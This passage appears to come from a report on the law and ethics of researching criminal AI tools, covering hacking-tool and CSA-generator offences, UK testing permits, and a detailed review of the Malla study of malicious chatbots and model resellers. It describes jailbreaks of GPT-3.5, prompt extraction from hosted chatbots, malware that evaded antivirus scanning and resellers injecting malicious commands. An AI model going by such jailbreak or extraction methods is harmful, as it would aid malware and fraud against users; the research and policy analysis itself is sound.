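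The treaty covers tools designed "primarily" for crime, and only when the person acts "without right" and intends the tool to be used for one of these crimes. Its drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but exclusive design would have been very hard to prove. Covering every tool that criminals could use would have caught ordinary software.

Article 6 also exempts people whose purpose is not to commit such a crime, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Authorised testing is only an example, so other honest purposes can qualify too. A United Nations convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, contains a similar offence and exemption, but it takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it.

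The table compares the treaty with three laws that contain versions of the same offence: an EU directive on attacks against information systems, the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* and the German Criminal Code.

| Law, and the version described | Is obtaining covered? | Intent required | What a researcher could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 (2001) | Yes, and so is possession | That the tool be used for a computer crime | A different purpose, such as authorised testing |
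| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 (2013) | Yes, but not possession alone | That the tool be used for a computer crime | A legitimate purpose, or that the case is minor |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A (as amended in 2015) | Yes, but not possession alone | To use the tool for a hacking offence, to assist one, or to have it supplied for one | No such plan, and control over who else gets the tool |
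| German Criminal Code, section 202c (as amended in 2015) | Yes, for oneself or for somebody else | To prepare the crime of spying on or intercepting data | The computer owner's consent, or records of a lawful plan |

According to the EU directive's preamble, a tool very well suited to crime may still have been made for legitimate security testing, so prosecutors must prove a direct intention that the tool be used for an offence. But a directive only sets a minimum, and each member country writes its own law to meet it, so a researcher in France or Poland has to check that country's law.

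In the UK, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 originally covered people who obtained a tool to supply it to others. A 2015 amendment added people who obtain one for their own use. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The section has no special defence for researchers, so they have to rely on the prosecution being unable to prove criminal intent.

Supplying a tool is riskier than obtaining one. Under section 3A, a person commits an offence by supplying a program while believing that it is likely to be used for hacking, even if they don't want it to be. A British laboratory that buys a malware-writing program and studies it in private is fairly safe from prosecution, but it may not be if it sends a copy to a stranger who claims to be a fellow researcher. This limits how freely research teams can share the tools they buy.

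German researchers were more worried, because section 202c doesn't mention testing. Since 2007 it has covered anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by obtaining programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. Security professionals feared that these programs included ordinary tools that both they and criminals use. A security company's manager, a university teacher and a private computer user challenged the section in the Federal Constitutional Court.

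On 18 May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because it found that the section did not put them at risk. It reasoned that the section covers a program only if someone developed or altered it intending it to be used for crime, and that suitability for crime is not enough. That intention must be visible from outside, for example in the program's design or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal uses. The court added that even someone who obtains real malware commits no offence if they use it to test a client's computers with the client's permission, since they aren't preparing a crime.

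Only the second part of that reasoning helps the buyer of a criminal AI tool, because a seller who advertises a chatbot as a malware writer has made its criminal purpose public. The buyer would have to argue that they were not preparing a break-in, which should be true of a team that only wants to measure what the chatbot can do. However, the court was considering security tests ordered by a client, so a team without a client would be applying its reasoning to a new situation.

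#### Chatbots and stolen keys

These laws predate criminal chatbots, and it is unclear whether a monthly subscription counts as obtaining a program, since the customer gets only a login. A researcher without criminal intent has a defence either way. Asking the chatbot for malware could count as producing a hacking tool, but that offence also requires criminal intent.

A stolen API key is an access code under all four laws. A researcher who buys one to query the model plans to enter a company's system without permission, even if the queries are for research. Such unauthorised access is very probably the crime that the laws require the buyer to have in mind. A buyer who only wants to return the key to its owner has still paid a thief, but does not plan to enter the system.

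The written plan that the US Justice Department recommended would also be useful evidence in most of Europe, where a case would depend mainly on intent.

### Reforms in Portugal and the UK

Portugal has gone further than most countries in protecting researchers by statute. Decree-Law 125/2025, published on 4 December 2025, added Article 8-A to Portugal's cybercrime law. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) describes it as a safe harbour that can cover unauthorised access and data interception if the researcher's only aim is to find vulnerabilities and improve security. The decree-law came into force on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026).

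Portugal's revised cybercrime law protects security researchers only if they do not act for economic advantage or violate protected personal data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. They must also promptly report what they find, and they may not use malware, phishing or attacks that overload a system.

Article 8-A protects people who look for vulnerabilities in computer systems, so it would do little for somebody in Lisbon who bought a criminal chatbot to see how well it writes malware. It might help a researcher who found a vulnerability in the seller's website, but they would then have to tell the seller about it, and few researchers would want to help a criminal fix it.

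Britain has been debating a narrower change. On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" that would let researchers find and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026 two opposition MPs proposed requiring ministers to review the Computer Misuse Act. One wanted the review to consider a tightly defined defence to section 1, the basic offence of unauthorised access. Both MPs withdrew their proposals after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*.

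In May 2026 the UK government announced that it would amend the Computer Misuse Act through the National Security Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point. But a week later, in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the plans said the proposed defence for researchers would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, before confirming it was real. They would also have to be British nationals, hold a particular professional accreditation that only about 300 people had, and do the tests themselves.

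The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal. Limiting the defence to 300 people seems an odd way to stop criminals from using it, though a government may reasonably fear that they would use a broad one. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said that tying protection to certifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

The defence described in May would hardly affect test purchases, since section 3A already requires criminal intent. British researchers are more exposed when they enter a criminal's server to see what is there, which The Record describes as standard practice elsewhere. A senior officer told one researcher who had done this while working with the police not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may well be right, but an insurer is unlikely to accept that assurance.

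In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft law that would have exempted people who access a system to find a vulnerability and report it. The governing coalition collapsed that month, before parliament could pass the draft.

### The UK offence of having an image generator

The reforms of hacking law don't cover AI tools that generate child sexual abuse images. Producing or possessing such images was already illegal in the UK, but possessing a model built to make them was not. Offenders had been training ordinary image models further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) mentions an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims.

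Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term covers anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or facilitate their creation, including a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

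A person can commit the possession offence without intending to create any images. The accused then has to prove a defence. One defence covers people who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what they had. Another covers people who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence would help a researcher who sought out a generator.

The Act also protects the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and people assisting it with online safety. A broader defence covers acts done for "the prevention, detection or investigation of crime" anywhere in the world. It isn't limited to the police, so a security company tracing a seller might be able to use it. An academic measuring how realistic the images are would have a weaker case. No court had interpreted the defence by August 2026, because the offence was not yet in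 force.

A researcher who has a defence for possessing the generator would still need another for using it. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, creating a realistic fake photograph of child abuse counts as making an indecent image, and a researcher who asks the generator for new images has usually chosen to make them. English law accepts a "legitimate reason" as a defence for possessing such an image but not for making one, where the defences are much narrower. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the High Court said that academic research could be a legitimate reason for possession, but that courts should treat the claim with some scepticism and ask whether a genuine researcher had no alternative to holding the material.

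The offence probably doesn't cover general-purpose image models. According to the factsheet, it will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse images. An uncensored image model is a harder case. Somebody has removed its safeguards, perhaps to make adult pornography, but it may also produce abuse images. Whether that person adapted it "for use" in creating abuse images would depend on evidence of their intent, such as how they advertised the model.

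Researchers who only read forums also need to be careful. The UK already bans possession of guides on sexually abusing children, and section 75 of the Act will extend the ban to guides on creating abuse images. A researcher who automatically copies everything on a forum could save such a guide without noticing.

British companies can't easily avoid the generator offence by working elsewhere, because it will also apply to acts abroad by UK nationals and bodies incorporated in the UK. A director who consents to a company's offence commits it too. By contrast, British firms reportedly move some hacking research to countries with clearer laws.

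The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but section 72 does not take effect until the Home Secretary or another minister sets a start date by regulation. Ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland decide when their versions begin. In August 2026 the official text still marked all three provisions as not in force, with no date appointed.

### Permission to test

In November 2025 the Home Office proposed a way to let selected organisations run tests that would otherwise be criminal. Its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025) explained that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI model could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people without their consent. Developers therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

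An earlier version of the bill allowed only tests involving child abuse material. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, told the opposition that the new version added the other two kinds of image and also covered text such as advice on grooming children. The new version is therefore relevant to chatbots as well as image generators.

These proposals became sections 111 and 112 of the Act. They let the Secretary of State write regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including possessing a child abuse image generator and making indecent images of children. Testers may investigate whether a tool was built to create illegal material, or whether an ordinary tool can be used to create it. Both a study of a criminal service and an AI company's test of its own model could therefore qualify.

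The Act does not list who may test. In the House of Lords, a minister spoke of supporting government bodies, public safety organisations and technology companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The Home Office memorandum refers more generally to organisations with "a legitimate need" to test, and allows the government to authorise its own staff. A university could apply if the eventual rules let it, but it has no right to a permit.

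The regulations may attach conditions to each permit, require fees and let ministers suspend or withdraw it. A tester who breaks the conditions could face a new offence punishable by a fine. The Act leaves the technical conditions to the regulations or to the Secretary of State. Sensible conditions might limit who may see the output and how long they may keep it, specify how they must destroy it, and protect the staff who have to look at it.

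The power to write these regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but ministers can't issue permits until both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations. Until then, a British researcher can't rely on the scheme, even for a well-designed test.

The scheme gives ministers a lot of control over who can check AI companies' claims. A company with a permit could test its own model and publish only the good results, while an independent critic without one could not repeat the tests. But letting anybody who claims to be a researcher generate abuse images would be far worse. Ministers could deal with much of the problem by giving permits to some independent testers and requiring every tester to publish its methods and overall results.

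### The United States and the European Union

The main US federal statutes on child sexual abuse material punish people for images rather than for having a generator. They cover photographs of real abuse, computer-made images indistinguishable from such photographs, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A separate statute covers obscene images of children, even if the children don't exist. There is no general exception for research or testing AI models.

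One defence protects a person who possesses fewer than three images, lets nobody else see them, and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement. It might help a researcher who came across an image by accident, but it would not cover a test that deliberately produced dozens.

Constitutional law is more complicated for images that involve no real child. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images, relying on an older Supreme Court decision about what people may keep at home. The judge let charges of producing and distributing the images stand, and the government appealed the dismissal. The ruling would offer little protection to a laboratory that generates such images in a workplace and shows them to colleagues.

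*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Liu, drew on interviews with people at technology platforms, among others, and found that legal risk was holding back companies' efforts to test their models for such material. A developer who gets past a model's safeguards in one of these tests has created an image that may be illegal. In January 2026 Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and researcher at Stanford University, argued in *The New York Times* that Congress should give companies legal protection for this testing.

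The PROACTIV AI Data Act of 2025, a Senate bill, would encourage developers to search their training data for known abuse images and limit the liability of those who follow federal guidance in doing so. Cleaner data would make models less dangerous, but the bill as introduced would not let testers ask a finished model for illegal images.

British and American companies therefore face much the same obstacle, although the UK has created a power to remove it. An American researcher can't use a British permit as a defence to federal charges. A team with members in both countries would need to comply with both sets of laws, or keep the American members away from the images and the systems that hold them.

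EU law leaves more room for national exceptions. Directive 2011/93 requires countries to punish people who knowingly acquire or possess abuse material "without right", but its preamble allows them to provide a defence for scientific purposes. German law, for example, exempts acts that serve only to carry out official or professional duties, or tasks agreed with a state body. A German university would be much safer with such an agreement in writing than relying on its own view of its professional duties.

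In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a revision to bring AI-generated images more clearly within the directive. In June 2025 the European Parliament asked for it to also cover AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse crimes, and began negotiations with the member governments. The wording resembles the Budapest Convention's description of hacking tools. The effect on researchers will depend largely on whether the negotiators also adopt the convention's requirement of criminal intent. Even after the EU adopts a revision, member countries will need time to change their own laws.

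### Studying "nudify" services without making images

The law on "nudify" services is less strict about having the tool. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images, but not to buy or possess one. The offence took effect on 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. The accused has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown.

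Using a service that generates fake intimate images can be a crime. On 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force separate offences of creating and requesting fake intimate images of an adult without that person's consent. A researcher who uploads a stranger's photograph to see whether the service works therefore risks prosecution and also wrongs that person. If the photograph shows somebody under 18, the much stricter laws on child abuse images apply.

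Researchers have learned a good deal without taking that risk. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 popular websites for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). They recorded details that can be collected without a nude image: whom the sites targeted, which features they advertised and how customers could pay. Most of the sites were explicitly for undressing women. Some offered to put the person in the photograph into sexual positions, and payment options included credit cards and cryptocurrency.

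The same is true of research on the companies that keep such sites running. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudify websites and found that 62 used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. It estimated that the sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. A team that also needed to identify a seller's bank, as the spam researchers did, could buy credits and leave them unused. This would still give the seller money, but it would not harm anyone by using their photograph.

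Researchers can also use public listings to study models for making fake images of particular people. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt used the descriptions and download counts on model-sharing sites to identify nearly 35,000 of these models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. The listings let the researchers measure availability and apparent demand. Running the models would have told them more about quality, but it would have meant making intimate images of real people.

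The main thing these studies can't measure is whether a site delivers what it advertises. It may promise realistic results and deliver blurred ones, or take the money and deliver nothing. For policy, this often matters less than with malware, because a poor fake can still humiliate the person it shows. It matters more to a researcher who needs examples of a service's output to build a detector.

A consenting adult could supply the photograph for such a test, which would probably avoid the English offences of creating and requesting an image. But the service would then have the photograph and the fake nude, and nobody could make the seller delete them. A junior researcher might also find it hard to refuse a supervisor who asked for a volunteer. An artificial face avoids these problems, but the person shown has no real age, so if the result looks like a child, the team may have made an illegal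 image. An ethics board should therefore ask what a test would add to what the website's own pages already show, which for most studies will be very little.

### Checking training data by image hash

Researchers can also look for abuse images in a model's training data without opening the images. The best-known example is David Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined LAION-5B, a public collection of nearly six billion links to images with captions, which developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

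The method relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for images that their analysts have confirmed as illegal. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses a perceptual hash, which stays similar when someone resizes or slightly alters the image.

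LAION-5B contained links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves, along with automatic scores for how likely each picture was to be sexual. Thiel used the scores to choose links and sent them to PhotoDNA's matching service, which could check the pictures without him having to download them. He also used software to find entries that resembled the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which has the legal authority to view child sexual abuse material, helped verify the results. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed many of them.

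The finding meant that anyone who had downloaded all the pictures the dataset linked to, including other researchers, probably had illegal images on their computers, even if they had never looked at them. LAION, the non-profit that had published the dataset, withdrew it. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links, which it had found by comparing its data with lists from child protection organisations.

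Hash matching finds only abuse images that somebody has already reported and confirmed, so it misses new ones. Many of the links in LAION-5B had also stopped working before Thiel checked them, so his figure was probably an undercount. An audit of this kind can't show what a trained model will produce. A model may be dangerous even if its training data contained no known abuse images, so auditing the data can't replace the tests that the British scheme is meant to allow.

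Researchers can turn to organisations that already have permission to handle the images for evidence about them. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity whose analysts assess reported material under an arrangement with police and prosecutors. It examined more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. A university team can use these counts, or ask the charity to answer a specific question from its records, without receiving any images.

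## The first university study that bought criminal AI services

In 2023, four computer scientists at Indiana University Bloomington looked for the criminal chatbots that had begun to appear on underground markets and tried to buy them. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), titled after their short name for malicious applications built on language models, reported the results at the 2024 USENIX Security conference. More than half of the tools they obtained had stopped working by March 2024, so the study is now a historical case. But it described the purchases, including the ones that went wrong, in more detail than ThreatDown or Trend Micro did.

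### Nine tools out of fourteen

The team searched nine markets and forums with 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings, the last of them in October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4 and checked what remained by hand, which left 25 advertisements for 14 services. DarkGPT cost 78 cents for 50 messages, and BLACKHATGPT cost $199 a month.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 tools. They always asked for a free sample first and paid only if the seller didn't provide one. Two sellers provided samples, and the researchers bought the other seven tools.

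The DarkBERT seller became alarmed when the researchers asked what the product could do and how well, and refused to sell. Some other sellers correctly suspected them of being "white hat" researchers. WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT all promised to email access automatically once a cryptocurrency payment had cleared. The researchers paid all three and received nothing. They don't explain why they never got the remaining service, DarkBARD.

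Lin and colleagues don't state what they spent. If they paid the list price once for each service, they spent roughly $760 to $850, depending on which two samples were free, plus 20 tokens of a forum's own currency. The three orders that never arrived account for about half of that.

Three shops kept the researchers' money, which complicates the usual defence of test purchases, that a little money buys valuable knowledge. Forum users had already complained that WormGPT never delivered, and had called FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD scams. A purchase is better evidence than a complaint, which a rival could have invented, but it shows only what happened to one order. The seller may never have had a working product, or may have had one and withheld it after guessing who was buying.

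The failed purchases also limit the study's conclusions. Lin and colleagues did not test how well WormGPT, the best-known brand, or BLACKHATGPT, the most expensive, worked. They found no clear link between price and quality, but this finding applies only to the sellers who delivered.

### The safeguards

Indiana's ethics board approved the study, whereas the board in San Diego had declined to review the spam purchases. The researchers worked with the board's counsel to write guidelines for their conversations and purchases. The two examples they give are always to ask for a free sample and never to try to find out who a seller is. They don't mention whether any seller wanted a good review in return for a sample.

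They also studied 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people can build and share their own. They used a single account there, kept to the daily limits and deleted their chats after each session. The free chatbots gave 26,730 answers, about 96% of the total, and the nine services gave the other 1,107.

The researchers assessed the study against the Menlo principles and stated a "steadfast belief" that the benefits far outweighed the risks. They cited five earlier studies, including the spam study, as precedents for buying from criminals.

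The researchers don't mention setting a spending limit, checking the sanctions list or contacting the police. They also don't mention asking OpenAI for permission, although some of the tools passed the researchers' requests for malware to OpenAI's models. Mirian and colleagues, by contrast, had Google's permission before they hired anyone to break into an account. The guidelines may cover some of these precautions, but they are unpublished, so other teams can't copy them.

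### Guidance written for police

Lin and colleagues write that their approach was "legally deployed under the sting operation guidance". They cite Newman's guide *Sting Operations* (2007), which the US Department of Justice funded. A reader could easily mistake the guide for a legal rule that permits undercover purchases.

The guide belongs to a series written for police officers. According to a notice at the front, the opinions are Newman's and not necessarily the department's official position. Newman wanted to help police forces decide whether a sting was a good idea. He left out the details of running one and did not review stings by private organisations.

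The Indiana purchases don't fit Newman's definition of a sting well either. Newman writes that, with some exceptions, a sting has four elements: an opportunity to commit a crime, a likely offender as the target, deception by a police officer or someone acting for one, and arrests at the end. The researchers used deception, but they weren't acting for the police and nobody was arrested. Their guidelines also forbade them to identify the sellers, which a sting normally aims to do.

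In *Negative Features of Sting Operations*, a chapter available online from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, Newman also warns that stings can increase the crime they target by creating new opportunities to commit it. When stings do reduce crime, the effect typically lasts a year at most. If this applies to researchers at all, it is a reason for caution.

None of this makes the purchases unlawful. But the 2007 guide gives a university no permission, so later teams shouldn't copy the citation. The Justice Department's 2020 paper on buying from criminal markets would have supported the purchases better, though it addresses private companies.

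### What one customer added to WormGPT's income

Cryptocurrency payments are public, so anyone who knows a seller's address can add up what it received. Lin and colleagues found a Bitcoin address and an Ethereum address that WormGPT used. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, these received 84 payments, which the researchers valued at $28,325. A month's subscription cost €109 (about $120), or 0.4% of that sum.

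The valuation looks wrong, however. The researchers value the Bitcoin income of 0.2414 bitcoin at $26,783, which implies a price of about $111,000 per bitcoin, but a bitcoin cost roughly $25,000 to $30,000 in those weeks. They also value the 2.41 ether at $1,542, less than half its market value at the time. At market prices, the two amounts were worth about $10,000 to $12,000 together.

The amounts in coins are probably correct, because they give an average payment of about $120 to $140, close to the price of one month, whereas the dollar total gives $337. If so, one month's fee was about 1% of WormGPT's known income over nearly two months, which is around the bottom of the range for the researchers who bought fake Twitter accounts. The true share may be lower, since WormGPT could have had other addresses.

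Either share is small, but the €109 went to a seller who sent nothing in return. The researchers may not have needed to pay to estimate the revenue, because a checkout page has to show an address before the customer can send money. They don't say whether the total includes their own payment. Some of the other customers may also have received nothing, since money kept arriving after WormGPT's maker announced in August that it was closing.

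### What the nine tools revealed

The researchers identified the backend models in several ways. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which showed that both passed requests to older OpenAI models without a jailbreak. XXXGPT had a demonstration version on Poe, where the page listed GPT-3.5 as the model. Network traffic showed that BadGPT also used GPT-3.5.

The team had only clues about which models DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT used, so they built a program to recognise models by their answers. They gave six candidate models 20 requests for malicious code, varied the randomness setting, and collected 15,114 answers. A neural network trained on these answers told the six models apart with 87% precision and recall. It attributed DarkGPT to OpenAI's Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. The match with the earlier clues matters because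 the program could only choose among the six candidates and would have misidentified a service that used any other model.

Researchers can sometimes learn this without buying the service. Hughes and colleagues quote the seller of one widely reported criminal chatbot, who announced on leaving the market that it had run on GPT-J 6B and that anyone could get similar results with that model.

The quality of the output was harder to judge without access. Lin and colleagues took 31 requests from the sellers' own advertisements and gave each one to every tool three times. For malicious code, they measured how often the code compiled, meaning a computer could turn it into a program. They then checked whether it got past VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products.

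About two-thirds of EscapeGPT's answers compiled, and VirusTotal flagged none of those. DarkGPT, which cost 78 cents for 50 messages, did almost as well. XXXGPT cost $90 a month, and its code compiled 5% of the time. WolfGPT wrote the best phishing emails, two-thirds of which were readable and got past a spam filter.

Two security professionals examined 30 programs that compiled and avoided detection, half of them from the free chatbots, and found four harmless. The researchers also tested whether the nine tools could exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre program. Of 50 attempts, 22 compiled and none worked. Some only printed a description of the flaw. Seven of 39 attempts succeeded against a training program that is insecure by design.

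The phishing material wasn't very convincing either. In a survey, 83 people recognised 78% of the phishing emails from criminal AI tools, compared with 69% of older ones written by people. They were suspicious in general, and mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing. The emails had no sender addresses, so the survey tested only the text.

These results suggested that the tools were weaker than advertised, when there was little other evidence. The researchers also looked for signs that criminals had used such output. None of the researchers' malware samples had been on VirusTotal before, and nothing in 71 recent phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages closely matched the tools' output. But they had tried only a few dozen requests, so they could easily have missed real cases.

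The team gave GPT-3.5 the same kinds of requests, using jailbreaks that were already public. The code often resembled what the criminal tools had produced, which reduces the need for similar purchases. One program from MakerGPT scored 0.84 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. By 2025, people were sharing instructions and scripts for building substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, according to the later study of uncensored models by Lin and colleagues.

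### Publishing 182 jailbreaks

Lin and colleagues put 182 jailbreak prompts in a public repository, along with 45 requests, taken from the sellers' advertisements, for malware and phishing material. They hoped AI developers would use the prompts to improve their filters and train their models to refuse.

The release was less dangerous than the number makes it sound. Anybody could already read 127 of the prompts on Poe or FlowGPT, and criminals in 2023 had many other jailbreaks to choose from. Earlier studies had collected 744 others, and 96 of those still worked on GPT-3.5 when the researchers used them to request malicious code.

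Publishing the remaining 55 prompts is harder to defend. Three came from the source code of services. The other 52 were hidden by the makers of free chatbots, and the researchers got them by tricking the chatbots into revealing their instructions. Publication gave everybody access to prompts that had been hard to obtain. The people best placed to use them for defence worked at a handful of companies that the researchers were already writing to. The researchers could have sent the prompts to those companies privately, given other researchers access on request and published only a description of how the prompts worked.

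The case for full publication is that other researchers can check the results, and a small developer that nobody thought to contact can test its own model. Access on request would have met most of the need for checking, though it requires the original researchers to decide who deserves the material.

The paper also named all 14 services, compared the quality of nine and gave the web addresses of several sellers' shops in its references. Mirian and colleagues had withheld such names. The damage was probably slight, but only by luck. EscapeGPT and DarkGPT, the best at writing malware, had already closed. Three shops were still open in June 2024. One sold XXXGPT, whose code hardly ever compiled, and the other two belonged to the sellers of WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT, who had kept the researchers' money. A criminal who followed the references might well have been cheated.

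### Reports that changed little

The team reported its findings to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and to Poe and FlowGPT, the two websites that hosted the free chatbots. Poe asked for the names of the chatbots in November 2023. The researchers had contacted FlowGPT in October, but it had not replied by the time they submitted the paper.

In March 2024, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available, about three-quarters of the total. The researchers found no clear evidence that their reports had caused the other chatbots' removal. The chatbots on FlowGPT had been used about 10,600 times on average, nearly three times as often as a sample of the site's popular ordinary chatbots, so the site would have lost some traffic by removing them.

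On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired the old models behind three of the paid services, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, and the services stopped working. OpenAI apparently did not intend to shut them down.

The researchers were right to report the chatbots, even though they couldn't force a website to act. But people who find a software flaw usually give the manufacturer time to fix it before they publish. At the last check before this paper appeared, most of the chatbots it described were still running, and the jailbreaks behind them presumably still worked. That is another reason to have held back the hidden prompts. It is also why a team planning a purchase shouldn't count removals as a benefit unless the company has agreed beforehand to act, as Twitter did.

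### Later purchases from resellers of model access

University researchers have since made test purchases from AI resellers, also called relays or shadow APIs, which forward a customer's request to a well-known model and send back the answer. Resellers often charge less than the model's developer, or serve countries where the developer doesn't sell. Their services aren't criminal AI tools as such, since many customers want ordinary answers, but buyers face some of the same problems. The seller may be anonymous and may be breaking the developer's terms, and the customer can't see which model answers or whose account pays for it.

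In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025 they bought access from three of them and tested 24 model offerings, 11 of which failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, the models sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own model.

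Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten cheap resellers gave noticeably different answers from the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, the gap between the two groups could be chance. Five resellers also reported thousands more units of input text than the developer counted for the same request, and the researchers could confirm that customers paid for the extra at one of them.

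The table compares how the three teams limited the harm.

| Study | What the researchers obtained | Limits on payment and use | Harmful requests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Nine criminal AI services | Free sample first; one account and daily limits on the hosting websites | Malware, phishing emails and phishing sites | Jailbreaks and product names published |
| Zhang and colleagues | Access through three resellers | As few queries as the statistics allowed; a short study period | Jailbreak tests | Jailbreaks and harmful answers withheld |
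| Wu and colleagues | Access through 20 resellers | For later additions, card or PayPal and a minimum deposit of $15 or less | None; ordinary questions and coding tasks | Resellers anonymous |

Zhang and colleagues were more careful than the Indiana team about publication. They kept the harmful answers on secure servers and published only overall scores. They also kept the study short, partly to avoid supporting the resellers' market. They shared their findings with the AI developers but not with the resellers, who might have changed their service in response.

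In their ethics appendix, the researchers acknowledge that the purchases may have broken the developers' terms, but they don't mention an ethics board or consider whether a reseller might be using stolen accounts. If one was, the jailbreak tests would have appeared to come from the account's owner.

Wu and colleagues avoided that problem by asking for nothing harmful. To check a reseller's model, they asked factual questions that the real model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong, then compared the reseller's answers with the developer's. This can't prove which model is answering, but it can show that the reseller's model doesn't behave like the developer's. The Indiana researchers, by contrast, had identified three backend models from answers to requests for malicious code.

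The rule about card payments and small deposits is also worth copying where possible. It limits the loss if nothing arrives, and the buyer may be able to dispute the charge. But as Wu and colleagues point out, it excludes sellers who accept only cryptocurrency, including many who sell criminal AI tools.

Free access also has risks. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, 2026) examined 28 paid resellers and 400 free ones. One paid and eight free services inserted malicious code into commands for the customer's computer to run, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. A researcher who asks for a free sample should be just as suspicious of its output as of a paid service's. Wu and colleagues never ran any command that a reseller returned.

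Researchers can answer some questions without using a service. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots into a service for other programs. By reading the code, the researchers traced 1,588 routes to 64 AI services. They found that 304 of the routes could choose or switch between accounts, which lets a user with several accounts combine their free allowances. Of the 62 services with available terms, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved. Public code can show how a tool gets its answers, but criminal sellers rarely publish theirs, and code can't show whether a paying customer would receive anything.

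## How security companies test criminal chatbots

Security companies test more criminal chatbots than universities do, but they usually say much less about how they obtained them. The Indiana researchers, by contrast, reported which sellers took their money and sent nothing. SlashNext, Cato Networks, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos left out some basic facts when they published their tests between 2023 and 2026.

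### How the companies got access

SlashNext, which sold protection against fraudulent email, published the first well-known test of WormGPT in July 2023. Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker who worked with the company, wrote the report. In the copy that Security Boulevard republished as *WormGPT* (2023), he says the team "gained access" through a forum associated with cybercrime but doesn't say whether anyone paid.

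The SlashNext team may have bought a subscription, accepted a free sample or used someone else's account. A seller who gives a researcher a sample may be hoping for publicity, and SlashNext did publicize the tool. The Indiana researchers paid for WormGPT and never received it, so it would be useful to know how Kelley got access.

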